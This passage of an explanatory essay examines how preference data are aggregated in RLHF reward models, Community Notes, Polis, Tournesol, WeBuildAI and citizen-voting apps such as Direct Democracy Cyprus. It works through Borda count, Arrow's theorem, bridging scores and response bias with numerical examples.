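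Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the options. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, and the option with the most points wins. The proof assumes that the model can give each option any score, that it learns from unlimited comparisons, and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared.

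The reason is fairly simple. Write p(a, b) for the share of people who prefer option a to option b, and s for the model's scores. Leaving aside any penalty on large scores, the model fits the data best when, for every option a:

sum over rivals b of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>a</sub> − s<sub>b</sub>)</sup>) = sum over rivals b of p(a, b)

The left side is the expected number of rivals that a beats under the model. The right side is the average number of rivals that voters actually place below a, which is a's Borda score divided by the number of voters. Raising the model's score for an option raises its left side, so options with more Borda points end up with higher model scores.

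The council that might close a street to cars could have three options. Fifty-one residents want full closure, would accept weekend closure, and like leaving the street open least. The other 49 prefer weekend closure, then leaving it open, then full closure.

| Option | Rank among the 51 | Rank among the 49 | Borda points | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the street | 1st | 3rd | 102 | 0 |
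| B: close it at weekends | 2nd | 1st | 51 + 98 = 149 | 0.71 |
| C: leave it open | 3rd | 2nd | 49 | −0.80 |

Full closure (A) beats each rival by 51 votes to 49, yet weekend closure (B) wins on Borda points and gets the model's highest score. (The table sets A's score to zero as a reference point.) The model also wrongly predicts that 67 per cent of residents prefer weekend closure to full closure, when only 49 per cent do. Because the model gives each option only one score, it cannot represent two groups who disagree, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

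There is a good case for A because a majority put it first and it would win a referendum against either alternative. If B were chosen, A's supporters could reasonably object that the majority should have decided the outcome.

B's supporters can answer that nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. One way to make this precise is to let every group veto a share of the options proportional to its size. The 49 could veto A (full closure) and the 51 could veto C (the open street), which leaves B (weekend closure). *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared familiar voting rules by a standard of this kind. Borda count came closest to meeting it, and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did worst. Every resident prefers B to C, so there is no case for C.

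However, if the council removes C from the list, A beats B by 51 to 49. An official who wanted weekend closure (B) could therefore get it by adding an option that everyone thinks is worse. Voters can also manipulate the result. If the 51 who prefer A pretend to like weekend closure least, the points become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate answers for a chatbot have the same incentive to misreport what they prefer.

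Which pairs people are asked to compare also affects the result. If the app had never asked anyone to compare B with C, the model would have put A first, even though people's opinions were the same. Apps rarely choose pairs at random, so the Borda result is only a guide to what a deployed system does.

### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose reading about it takes one point of benefit from each of 80 well-off students and gives 30 points to each of 20 poorer students. The information does far more good than harm, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

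Averaging numerical ratings would give the opposite result if people rated honestly and meant the same thing by a point. But it would also give more influence to people who had extreme feelings or were willing to fake them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit.

Software can at least show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each option a range of scores instead of a single score, and tested them on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For one version of the model, the options themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. A council could treat a drop like this as a warning that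 its average combines two groups with different views.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions at once. The method should produce a group ranking however people rank the options. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking should put x above y. The group's order of x and y should depend only on how individuals order those two. No single person's ranking should always prevail.

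Borda count fails the condition about pairs, as option C shows. Majority votes on each pair meet it, but they can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which leaves no group ranking. Better predictions of people's rankings would not solve this, because Arrow's theorem already assumes that the method has everyone's true ranking.

Arrow's theorem does not show that every result is arbitrary or that all rules are equally bad. It does not apply to a single yes-or-no question. It also does not apply to rules that use numerical ratings, though these rules assume that one person's seven can be compared with another's. Circles cannot arise if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their favourite, as with the three plans for the street. But the theorem does mean that nobody can justify leaving the choice of rule to an engineer on the grounds that one rule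 is technically correct.

Recent work asks a narrower question, which is how much average benefit a rule can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as:

distortion = average benefit of the best option / average benefit of what the method chooses

The figures are for the worst case over all possible populations, and a figure of 1 is perfect. Each person's benefit from an option lies between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the option that benefits them more. At β = 5, someone who gains 1 from one option and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time.

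If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Gölz and colleagues show that maximal lotteries achieve this limit. This rule picks the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and otherwise draws at random with odds that no rival can beat on average. The known guarantee for Borda count is weaker, even after *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) improved it to β(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>). At β = 5 this is about 5.1, so Borda guarantees residents about a fifth of the best possible average benefit, compared with about two-fifths for maximal lotteries.

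These are worst cases, and both rules probably do much better on ordinary decisions. Voters might also object to a law that passed by lottery. But the results count against treating pooled training as a neutral way to find out what people want. RLHF also normally keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour. With that restriction, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the distortion of a training method based on maximal lotteries stays near β/2.

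### Virtual democracy and prediction errors

Virtual democracy uses a separate model for each person instead of one shared model. The software predicts how every voter would rank the options in a new case, then applies a voting rule to the predictions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed this for ethical dilemmas in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) and applied it to what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. A car has no time to run 1.3 million voter models, so they condensed the models into one. When a decision can take longer, every model can have a vote, and the choice of voting rule matters.

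Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which rules would give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assumed that errors are random and that large errors are rarer than small ones:

chance of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ<sup>d</sup>

Here d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a worse model. Options next to each other in a person's ranking often change places, and options far apart rarely do.

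This is a serious problem for rules that follow majorities. Suppose that, among ten options, 60 people rank A first and B second, while 40 rank B first and A last, so A beats B by 60 to 40. If the model swaps neighbouring options a quarter of the time, about 15 of the 60 will appear to prefer B. Hardly any of the 40 will appear to prefer A, because they rank the two nine places apart. The predicted result is 55 to 45 for B. More voters would not help, because nearly all the errors favour B. Kahng and colleagues proved that every rule in a large family, including several well-known ones that respect pairwise majorities, can fail in this way even when the true majorities are large.

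Borda count is more robust to errors. In the example, it gives B 840 points and A 540 on the true rankings, and the 15 swaps change these totals only to 855 and 525. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options have clearly different average scores, the chance that random errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair changed places at the three lowest error levels.

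The proof shows that Borda reliably finds the Borda winner, which isn't the majority's choice here. The proof assumes that the model's mistakes about different people are independent. A language model that attributes the typical cyclist's opinions to every cyclist makes the same mistake thousands of times, and no voting rule can average out this shared error.

### WeBuildAI: who gets the food?

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried virtual democracy on a real problem faced by 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, sometimes a hundred or more times a day. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations, largely because staff chose what was convenient.

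The researchers recruited three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as driving time, local poverty, size and how recently they had received food. The researchers used the answers to train a model for each person. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and 15 people compared their model with their rule and chose one to represent them.

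Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule. One manager at a recipient organisation chose his own rule although it matched only 76 per cent of his answers to new questions, against 90 per cent for the trained model. According to Lee and colleagues, he thought policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case reactions. His choice counts against judging a preference agent by accuracy alone.

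For each donation, every model ranked the eligible organisations and the system added up Borda points. Votes were weighted by role, as all but one of the participants thought they should be. Their average answer gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. There were only three staff members, so each employee's model counted about eight times as much as a donor's. The software then showed the top twelve organisations, with reasons, to an employee, who made the final decision.

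Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what staff had done:

| Measure | Staff | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index; 0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
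| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food would have gone to more organisations and to poorer areas without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random would have spread it more evenly still, with an index of 32, but without favouring poorer areas. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the voting, because any consistent formula that considered poverty and past donations might have done as well. This was also a simulation, so it did not test whether organisations would accept the deliveries or volunteers would make the drives.

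Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food had no models because they rarely knew how the deliveries worked and the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Even so, the project is the best worked example of virtual democracy so far. Virtual democracy suits decisions that recur thousands of times with the same few features, a description that fits legislation much less well.

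### Community Notes: approval from both sides

Borda count treats the 51 and the 49 as 100 voters, regardless of who usually agrees with whom. Bridging ranks an item by how much people who usually disagree both approve of it.

The largest bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits this model to the ratings:

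predicted rating = μ + i<sub>rater</sub> + i<sub>note</sub> + f<sub>rater</sub> × f<sub>note</sub>

This is the film-rating formula, except that the biases are called intercepts and each vector is a single number. The two f values are viewpoint factors, and their product is large when the rater and the note are on the same side. The software works out these factors from who agrees with whom, without being told which side anyone is on. The note's intercept is the approval that the other terms can't account for.

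*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, November 2026) gives the main conditions for publication as a note intercept of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Notes must also pass further checks, such as a minimum number of helpful ratings relative to unhelpful ones. *Birdwatch* (2022) used the same intercept threshold of 0.40 and labelled notes at or below −0.08 "not helpful". Notes with intercepts between these two values needed more ratings.

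Suppose two notes each have 100 ratings, 80 from left-leaning raters with a factor of −1 and 20 from right-leaning raters with a factor of 1. Let μ be 0.2 and every rater's intercept be zero, and ignore the penalties for now.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left camp | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the right camp | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total approval | 80% | 80% |
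| Viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.6 |

X would publish Q but not P, although both have the same number of helpful ratings. In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the baseline, so the 20 people on the right have as much influence as the 80 on the left. A note does not need a majority on both sides, though. One approved by everyone on the left and 30 per cent of the right would have an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of −0.35, which meets both conditions.

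In practice the model also penalises large intercepts, five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors. It therefore credits approval to shared viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty acts roughly like nine extra ratings of zero:

note intercept = average remaining approval × k / (k + 9), where k is the number of ratings

Note Q, with its average of 0.6, would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40. This protects against publishing a note because of a few lucky ratings, but it also means that a favourable rating only slightly better than expected can lower a note's score and help to block it.

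### What Community Notes has achieved

Several studies that Laprevotte cites found that a published note cut resharing of a misleading post by 45 to 62 per cent. But X publishes only about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and notes have typically appeared after about 80 per cent of the engagement with a post. The programme has therefore had a much smaller effect on misinformation across the platform than on individual posts.

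Some of the delay comes from the rule itself. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the intercept condition in a reconstruction of X's main model. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. But 44 per cent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Since July 2025, X has allowed people to run AI programs that write Community Notes, while humans still rate the notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies collaborative notes, a newer kind that can go through several versions. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. AI can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them, so the rule for combining ratings now matters even more.

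Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings match or exceed, on eight measures, those of several notes that X has already published. Further tests block weak or fragile cases. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published about three-quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. When both systems published a note, the proposed rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Raters judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule had published. Raters in a replay can't react to seeing a note earlier, so a live trial might turn out differently.

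Meta now runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It decides how ratings determine which notes are published, although "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written", according to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026. Laprevotte describes Meta's algorithm as closed-source and reports that it published 6 per cent of proposed notes. Outsiders can reconstruct and criticise X's rule because X releases its code and data. Any public body that used such a system should also release its code and data.

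### X's trial with likes

In June 2025 X began testing bridging on ordinary posts. *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (Axios, 2025) reports that when a post got early likes, X could ask selected Community Notes contributors to rate it. They could say, for instance, that it was funny or that it brought people together on a divisive subject. X wanted to use the answers to build an open-source algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Axios that X's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

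Of these projects, this one comes closest to treating likes as votes, but the likes only helped nominate posts. Contributors then gave those posts deliberate ratings. According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post during the trial but might later help "spotlight" some posts. A second stage in July used a small random group of contributors.

Bridging prevents a large, enthusiastic faction from outvoting everyone else, but likes remain ambiguous. If supporters and opponents of the rent cap both like the comedian's video, it gets a high bridging score without revealing any agreement about rents.

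### Polis and Taiwan's rules for Uber

Polis, an open-source consultation tool, avoids much of this ambiguity by asking about statements instead of posts. A participant reads a short statement, such as "Drivers should carry passenger insurance", and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, so they have little opportunity to quarrel.

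Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's answers differ most, and uses these to place everyone on a flat map, where people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering program divides the people on the map into a few groups, and Polis shows which statements set each group apart and which ones several groups support.

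To find common ground, Polis can multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose two groups are the same size. If 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 55 per cent of each group agrees with has the same total support, but scores 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. (Polis slightly adjusts the rates so that a few votes cannot produce a score of 0 or 1.) Multiplying lowers the score for one-sided support more than the averaging in the Community Notes example does, since a statement that one group rejects entirely scores close to zero.

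In 2015, vTaiwan, a project that civic technologists ran with Taiwan's government, used Polis to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers lacked professional licences. One group of participants broadly supported Uber and another supported the taxi trade, but many people in both wanted safe rides, proper insurance and fair rules for all drivers. Officials took these points to a live-streamed meeting with Uber, taxi representatives and others. In 2016 the government created a category of licensed taxi that passengers could book through an app and that did not have to be yellow.

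The agreement did not end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed operators, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-hire firms. But the consultation gave the negotiators an agenda that both camps had helped to write. The votes were treated as evidence of what both camps might accept, not as a ballot, and ministers remained responsible for the rules. This is probably the safest way to use bridging in public decisions, because an official can notice when a popular statement is too vague to act on.

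### Tournesol: asking what others should see

Tournesol, a non-profit project that recommends YouTube videos, asks volunteers to judge videos with the public in mind. A volunteer sees two videos and moves a slider to show which one the platform should recommend more widely, and by how much. The volunteer can also compare them on criteria such as reliability and importance. Asking which video should be recommended is closer to a vote than asking which one the volunteer wants to watch. Volunteers can recommend a lecture they find dull if they think it is important.

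The software first uses an extended Bradley-Terry model to turn each volunteer's comparisons into personal scores. It then adjusts for differences in how volunteers use the scale. Finally, it uses a modified median to combine the personal scores, which limits how far one person can move the result. If five people score a video 20, 25, 30, 35 and −200, the mean is −18 but the ordinary median is 25. Tournesol supplements the modified median with checks on false accounts.

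A median limits the effect of extreme scores, but it is not a bridging method. If 60 per cent of the volunteers are in one camp and all love a video that the rest hate, the median will fall within the larger camp's scores. Tournesol's results therefore depend heavily on who volunteers.

### Minority claims

Critics of bridging worry that it rewards whatever offends nobody. A rule that rewards agreement between opposing camps will give a low score to a claim that one side dislikes, even if the claim is true and urgent. Early campaigns for women's votes, for example, would have scored badly with almost any pair of camps.

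Community Notes offers some support for this worry. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6 per cent of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024). Top-rated notes addressed questions such as whether French has a word for "toes", while many checkable claims about the election received no notes. Bridging can explain at most part of this, since it does not stop anyone from writing a note, and many notes fail because too few people rate them in time.

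Defenders of bridging usually reply that counting total approval is worse for minorities. In the earlier example, the other 80 raters would outvote the 20 right-leaning ones on every note. Bridging gives the two groups equal weight, so the majority can't publish a partisan note over the minority's objections. This veto protects a minority that wants to stop something, but does much less for one that needs something done.

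A group also has a veto only if the software has found it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still gives each person a single viewpoint number, to avoid reading too much into limited data, and expects to add more numbers as the data grow. Suppose a council proposes to remove the kerbs from a shopping street. Drivers and cyclists, who rarely agree, both like the idea. Blind residents object because they use kerbs to find their way, but they are one per cent of the town and are spread across both camps. The plan would get a very high bridging score, and their objection would get a low one.

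Adding more dimensions or smaller groups would help only if enough blind residents took part for the software to detect a pattern. The council would do better to consult them directly and require safe access in every plan before counting anyone's ratings.

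## Whose feedback is counted

The blind residents in the last example had at least recorded their objection. Most people in most towns would not have done so, and aggregation rules can only use ratings that people have given.

Suppose a town has 50,000 adults, and 30,000 of them have an account on the council's app. The app shows a proposal to 12,000 account holders, and 1,200 of them press a button to rate it. The council has ratings from 2.4 per cent of the town's adults. The 20,000 adults without an account may have no smartphone or may never have heard of the app. The 10,800 who saw the proposal and pressed nothing may have had no opinion or may just have been busy. The other 18,000 account holders could not rate the proposal because the app did not show it to them.

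People who never see a proposal are easy to overlook. A recommender system would show a proposal for a cycle path mostly to cyclists, and so collect mostly cyclists' likes. Because the council controls the software, it can prevent this by showing every proposal to a random selection of account holders and counting only their ratings. But this would still leave out people without accounts. Stray and colleagues include non-users among the people a recommender system has to serve, and list surveys, interviews and organised deliberation as ways of finding out what people think.

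### A few users supply most of the data

The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok had posted 98 per cent of all public videos by American adults there. About half of adult users had never posted one. Reactions are also concentrated, although pressing a button takes less effort than making a video. The political scientist Matthew Hindman and two colleagues studied popular public Facebook pages and groups in the United States, and reported in 2022 that 1 per cent of the active accounts produced 35 per cent of the interactions, such as likes, shares and comments.

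Users also differ from voters. In a 2023 Pew survey, 62 per cent of Americans under 30 said they used TikTok, against 10 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But older Americans vote at much higher rates than younger ones, so neither users nor voters accurately represent the adults who have to live with the result.

A large group of users is not necessarily representative. Almost 150,000 people used EU&I 2024, an app that compared their opinions with party programmes before the European elections. Its developers at the European University Institute still warned that these users did not represent all European citizens, according to Agence Europe's *European University Institute in Florence draws initial conclusions*. People who look for advice on how to vote are presumably more interested in politics than most.

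### Correcting for who answers

If the council knows how often different kinds of people rate proposals, it can correct the count. Suppose 1,000 residents see a proposal, 900 of them light users of the app and 100 heavy users. The heavy users like the proposal much less than the light users do, and they rate far more often.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
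| In favour | 540 (60%) | 30 (30%) | 570 (57%) |
| Share who rate | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Ratings for | 27 | 24 | 51 |
| Ratings against | 18 | 56 | 74 |

Support in the ratings is 51 out of 125, or about 41 per cent. A clear majority therefore appears as a minority, even though nobody lied or rated twice.

To correct this, the council divides each group's favourable ratings by the share of the group that rated. The light users' 27 favourable ratings become 27 / 0.05 = 540, and the heavy users' 24 become 24 / 0.8 = 30. The total is 570 out of 1,000, or 57 per cent, which is the true figure. Each light user who rated counts as 20 people, and each heavy user who rated counts as 1.25.

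The correction makes the estimate less certain, because 45 light users now represent 900, and a different 45 could have given a different result. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the council could not be confident that the proposal had a majority.

It also depends on the assumption that, within each group, people who rate hold the same mix of opinions as people who don't. When that is true, statisticians call the missing answers "missing at random" within the groups, a confusing name for gaps that have a known cause. When the opinion itself affects whether somebody answers, even among otherwise similar people, the answers are "missing not at random".

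Suppose the light users who oppose the proposal feel more strongly than those who support it, so that 7.5 per cent of opponents rate it, compared with 3.3 per cent of supporters. The app would then collect 18 ratings for and 27 against from light users. The response rate among light users is still 5 per cent, so the council would apply the same correction and estimate overall support at 39 per cent, when actual support is still 57 per cent.

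A second town would also produce 18 ratings for and 27 against if only 40 per cent of its light users supported the proposal, and supporters and opponents were equally likely to rate it. Here, the 39 per cent figure would be correct. The two councils would have identical data, although most people would support the proposal in the first town and oppose it in the second. Neither council could tell from the ratings which of these was true of its own town.

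Feedback buttons probably cause this problem all the time. Dislikes are much rarer than likes, but people are unlikely to approve of nearly everything they see. Many presumably scroll past posts they dislike without pressing the button.

### Why more ratings may not help

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that shows how much damage even a slight link between opinion and response can do:

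error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is true support, f is the share of the population that rates, and ρ is the correlation between supporting the proposal and rating it. In the table above, p is 0.57, f is 0.125 and ρ is about −0.12, which gives an error of −16 percentage points.

The formula contains the share of people who rate, but not their number. Suppose a country of 50 million adults is evenly split on a bill, and 1.5 per cent of supporters rate it but only 0.5 per cent of opponents do. The correlation between supporting the bill and rating it is 0.05, which few people would notice. But the government would collect half a million ratings and estimate support at 75 per cent. In a larger country with the same response rates, the estimate would be equally wrong but look more precise.

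### What weighting, sampling and identity checks can repair

Pollsters use the same kind of correction as the council. If too few young people answer, they give more weight to the young people who did. This corrects for differences between age groups, but not for differences within an age group between people who answer and people who don't.

Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber, won a seat in the European Parliament in 2024. In Brussels Signal's *I'm going to shake up Cypriot politics says MEP Panayiotou* (2026), he argues that polls miss his supporters because many of them are disengaged from traditional politics and unlikely to respond to pollsters. He says polls gave him 5 per cent before the 2024 election, in which he won about 20. In February 2026 his new party was polling at around 9 per cent, and in May it won 5.4 per cent. Multiplying the February figure by four, to correct for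 the error in 2024, would have predicted 36 per cent. Opinion may have shifted between February and May, so the result doesn't prove that the February polls were wrong, but it does suggest that a correction learned from one vote can fail badly at the next.

With a random sample, the council chooses people first and then asks them, so heavy users can't dominate. Some of those chosen won't reply, but the council knows how many and can ask them again. If 80 per cent reply and 57 per cent of those are in favour, support in the whole sample must lie between 46 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply is opposed, and 66 per cent, if they are all in favour. For the app's 125 ratings from 1,000 residents, the same calculation gives a range of 5 to 93 per cent. Real surveys often get response rates far below 80 per cent, which makes their ranges very wide too. Even so, the council would probably do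 better to spend money on persuading a few hundred chosen people to reply than on attracting thousands more volunteers.

Verified identity keeps out fake accounts and outsiders, and it lets the council give each resident one vote however often they press the button. It would not fix the error in the table, where everyone already had one vote and the count was still 16 points out. Checking identities can also put people off voting, especially if they think the operator could see how they voted. Cosma, in *Fidias ‘Direct Democracy’ Experiment, Not so Original*, describes criticism of Rousseau, the platform on which members of Italy's Five Star Movement chose candidates and policies. Critics said it could not guarantee that voters were anonymous to its managers or that each person cast only one ballot.

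### Filling in the missing votes

The council could instead use a preference model to predict what the 875 silent residents would have said. This is attractive because the count then includes everybody, even people with no time to take part. But the model has to learn from the people who did rate, so it needs an assumption much like the one behind weighting.

A model based only on whether somebody was a light or a heavy user would give each silent light user a 60 per cent chance of being in favour and each silent heavy user a 30 per cent chance. Adding these chances to the actual ratings gives 57 per cent in favour, or 39 per cent if opponents were more willing to rate. Both figures match those from weighting. A model that used more information about each person might make the assumption more plausible, although such models are often less accurate for some groups than for others. Nobody could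 check its predictions for people who have never answered anything.

The result would also look more reliable than it is. A report of 570 votes to 430 seems to come from 1,000 people, but 875 of those votes are guesses based on the other 125.

The estimate gets worse if the software turns each prediction into a whole vote. All 855 silent light users would be recorded in favour, because yes is the most likely answer for each of them, and all 20 silent heavy users would be recorded against. Together with the actual ratings, that makes 906 votes for and 94 against, or 91 per cent support for a proposal that 57 per cent of residents favour. The total is far too high even though each guess is the best available for that person. A council that wants an estimate should therefore add up the probabilities instead. A preference agent that has to cast a single yes or no vote can't do that, so millions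 of agents with weak information about their owners could turn a narrow lead into a landslide.

### Should silence count as abstention?

When people stay at home on election day, nobody guesses how they would have voted, and the result stands. There is a decent argument for treating silence on an app the same way. Some people don't care about a proposal, or think others understand it better, and filling in votes for them takes away their choice to let others decide.

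But silence is an abstention only if the person had a fair chance to answer. The 18,000 account holders who never saw the proposal had no such chance, and someone who scrolled past it at midnight barely had one. The civic button described earlier would help, because a resident who presses "I don't know enough" has clearly chosen not to take a side. For everyone else, the council could send a notice, keep the question open for a few weeks and publish how many people had not replied.

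Some countries have made voting compulsory. Cyprus used to, according to EACEA's *General context*. A milder measure is a quorum, which cancels a vote if too few people take part. But with a quorum, opponents can sometimes do more to block a proposal by staying at home than by voting against it. Suppose 1,000 residents can vote and at least 500 must do so. If 480 vote for a proposal and 40 against, it passes. If the 40 opponents stay at home, turnout is 480 and the proposal fails.

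For a binding decision, it is probably best to count people who don't vote as abstaining and to publish how many there were. Predictions of what they would have said can still be useful beside the result, as a warning that the people who voted may not be representative.

### Direct Democracy Cyprus

Panayiotou's party, Direct Democracy Cyprus, has tried to let citizens instruct their representatives by app. He began without identity checks, asking his followers on X in July 2024 whether he should support a second term for Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission. Elon Musk reposted the poll, and more than 100,000 accounts soon voted, 85 per cent of them against, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fidias holds online poll over whether to vote for von der Leyen* (2024).

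Panayiotou said he was asking "the people of my country". Cyprus Mail's *Fidias to vote against von der Leyen* (2024) reports that his Greek-language polls ended with 50,000 votes, 71 per cent of them against von der Leyen, and his English-language polls with 200,000, 82 per cent of them against. Four-fifths of the votes therefore came through polls open to English speakers anywhere in the world. He followed the majority, which was against her in both sets of polls.

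His app, Agorà, appeared in early 2025 and uses identity checks to restrict voting to Cypriot citizens. In *To understand the future of EU democracy*, Panayiotou (2026) says citizens have used it to "directly decide many of my votes in the Parliament", but he doesn't say how many took part. Turnout figures exist for two of the party's internal votes in March 2026.

In the first, members of the public chose the party's 56 candidates for the national parliament. Politis' *Fidias Calls for 'Radical Overhaul' of Political System* reports that 16,080 of the roughly 38,000 people registered on the app voted, a turnout of 42 per cent. A week later, only around 7,000 voted in the election for party president, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fidias elected president of Direct Democracy of Cyprus* (2026). That would be a turnout of less than 20 per cent if everyone registered could vote. Panayiotou won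 with 4,006 votes.

Ordinary Cypriot elections have higher turnout. EACEA's *Youth participation in representative democracy* gives figures of about 59 per cent for the 2024 European and local elections and 72 per cent for the 2023 presidential runoff. The real gap is larger, because the app's figures leave out everyone who never registered. The number of people who chose the candidates, 16,080, was only about 4 per cent of the number of valid votes in the parliamentary election that May.

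That comparison is a little unfair to the app, because parties usually choose their candidates without consulting the whole electorate. The figure of 16,080 is about four-fifths of the 20,159 votes that the party went on to win, which makes the selection process remarkably broad for a party of that size. Turnout may have fallen later because there were fewer candidates to bring in voters. More than 200 people had expressed interest in standing for parliament, and many of them presumably asked friends to vote, while only seven stood for president.

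People also vote in a general election only once every few years. To instruct MPs on every bill, they would have to respond every week, and few would do so every time. This would not matter much if those who did were typical of the party's supporters. But if they were mainly the angriest or the most loyal, a few thousand of them could direct all four of the party's MPs. The party holds only four of 56 seats, so the harm would be limited as long as other parties chose their positions in other ways.

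The new MPs' first important vote raised a more basic problem, because their party had not asked the app's users. In June 2026 all four helped re-elect Annita Demetriou, the leader of the conservative party Disy, as president of the House of Representatives. Evripidou (2026), in *Έχει και η κοροϊδία τα όριά της*, criticised the MPs' party for breaking its promise to have the app ready for this vote. Afxentiou (2026), in *Φειδίας για τη στήριξη στην Αννίτα*, reports that Panayiotou defended the choice by saying that the party had considered the final outcome, and that its philosophy was not to throw eggs or stones at the wall as the opposition did.

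Two party members, Ioannis Damianou and Nikos Loukas, complained in a video that the party should have found some way to take the public's opinion into account, though they did not object to Demetriou and still supported the party (Kiprinform, *Direct Democracy Cyprus members criticise party over House president vote process*, 2026). The MPs apologised on the party's podcast.

The app's users were not offered a vote, so low turnout cannot explain this episode. The party's leaders decided whether to consult the app, and its users could not force them to. A published rule could have helped, for example one requiring the MPs to abstain on any question not put to citizens through the app, unless an emergency leaves no time to ask.

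## How accurately models predict a citizen's choices

The four Cypriot MPs could in principle have used a preference model to estimate what the app's users wanted without asking them. How useful that estimate would be depends on how often such models are right. Researchers test this by hiding some of a person's answers from a model and counting how many it predicts correctly.

### The Brazilian experiment

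*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is the most direct test of Hidalgo's idea. Its data came from Brazucracia, a website that showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, about 33 each.

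The researchers fine-tuned six language models, training them further on examples from half of the participants. Each example contained a participant's short profile (age group, sex, education, political leaning and place of residence), a pair of proposals and the proposal the participant had picked. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their profiles. LLaMA-2 was right 77 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70 per cent, and Mistral and Falcon 69 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, and BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did no better.

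In this main test the models had no record of a test participant's own earlier choices, so two young, left-wing, male graduates in Rio de Janeiro would have received identical predictions. This is closer to a detailed breakdown of an opinion poll than to the personal agent Hidalgo described in his talk. A model that learned from each person's choices would probably predict more accurately.

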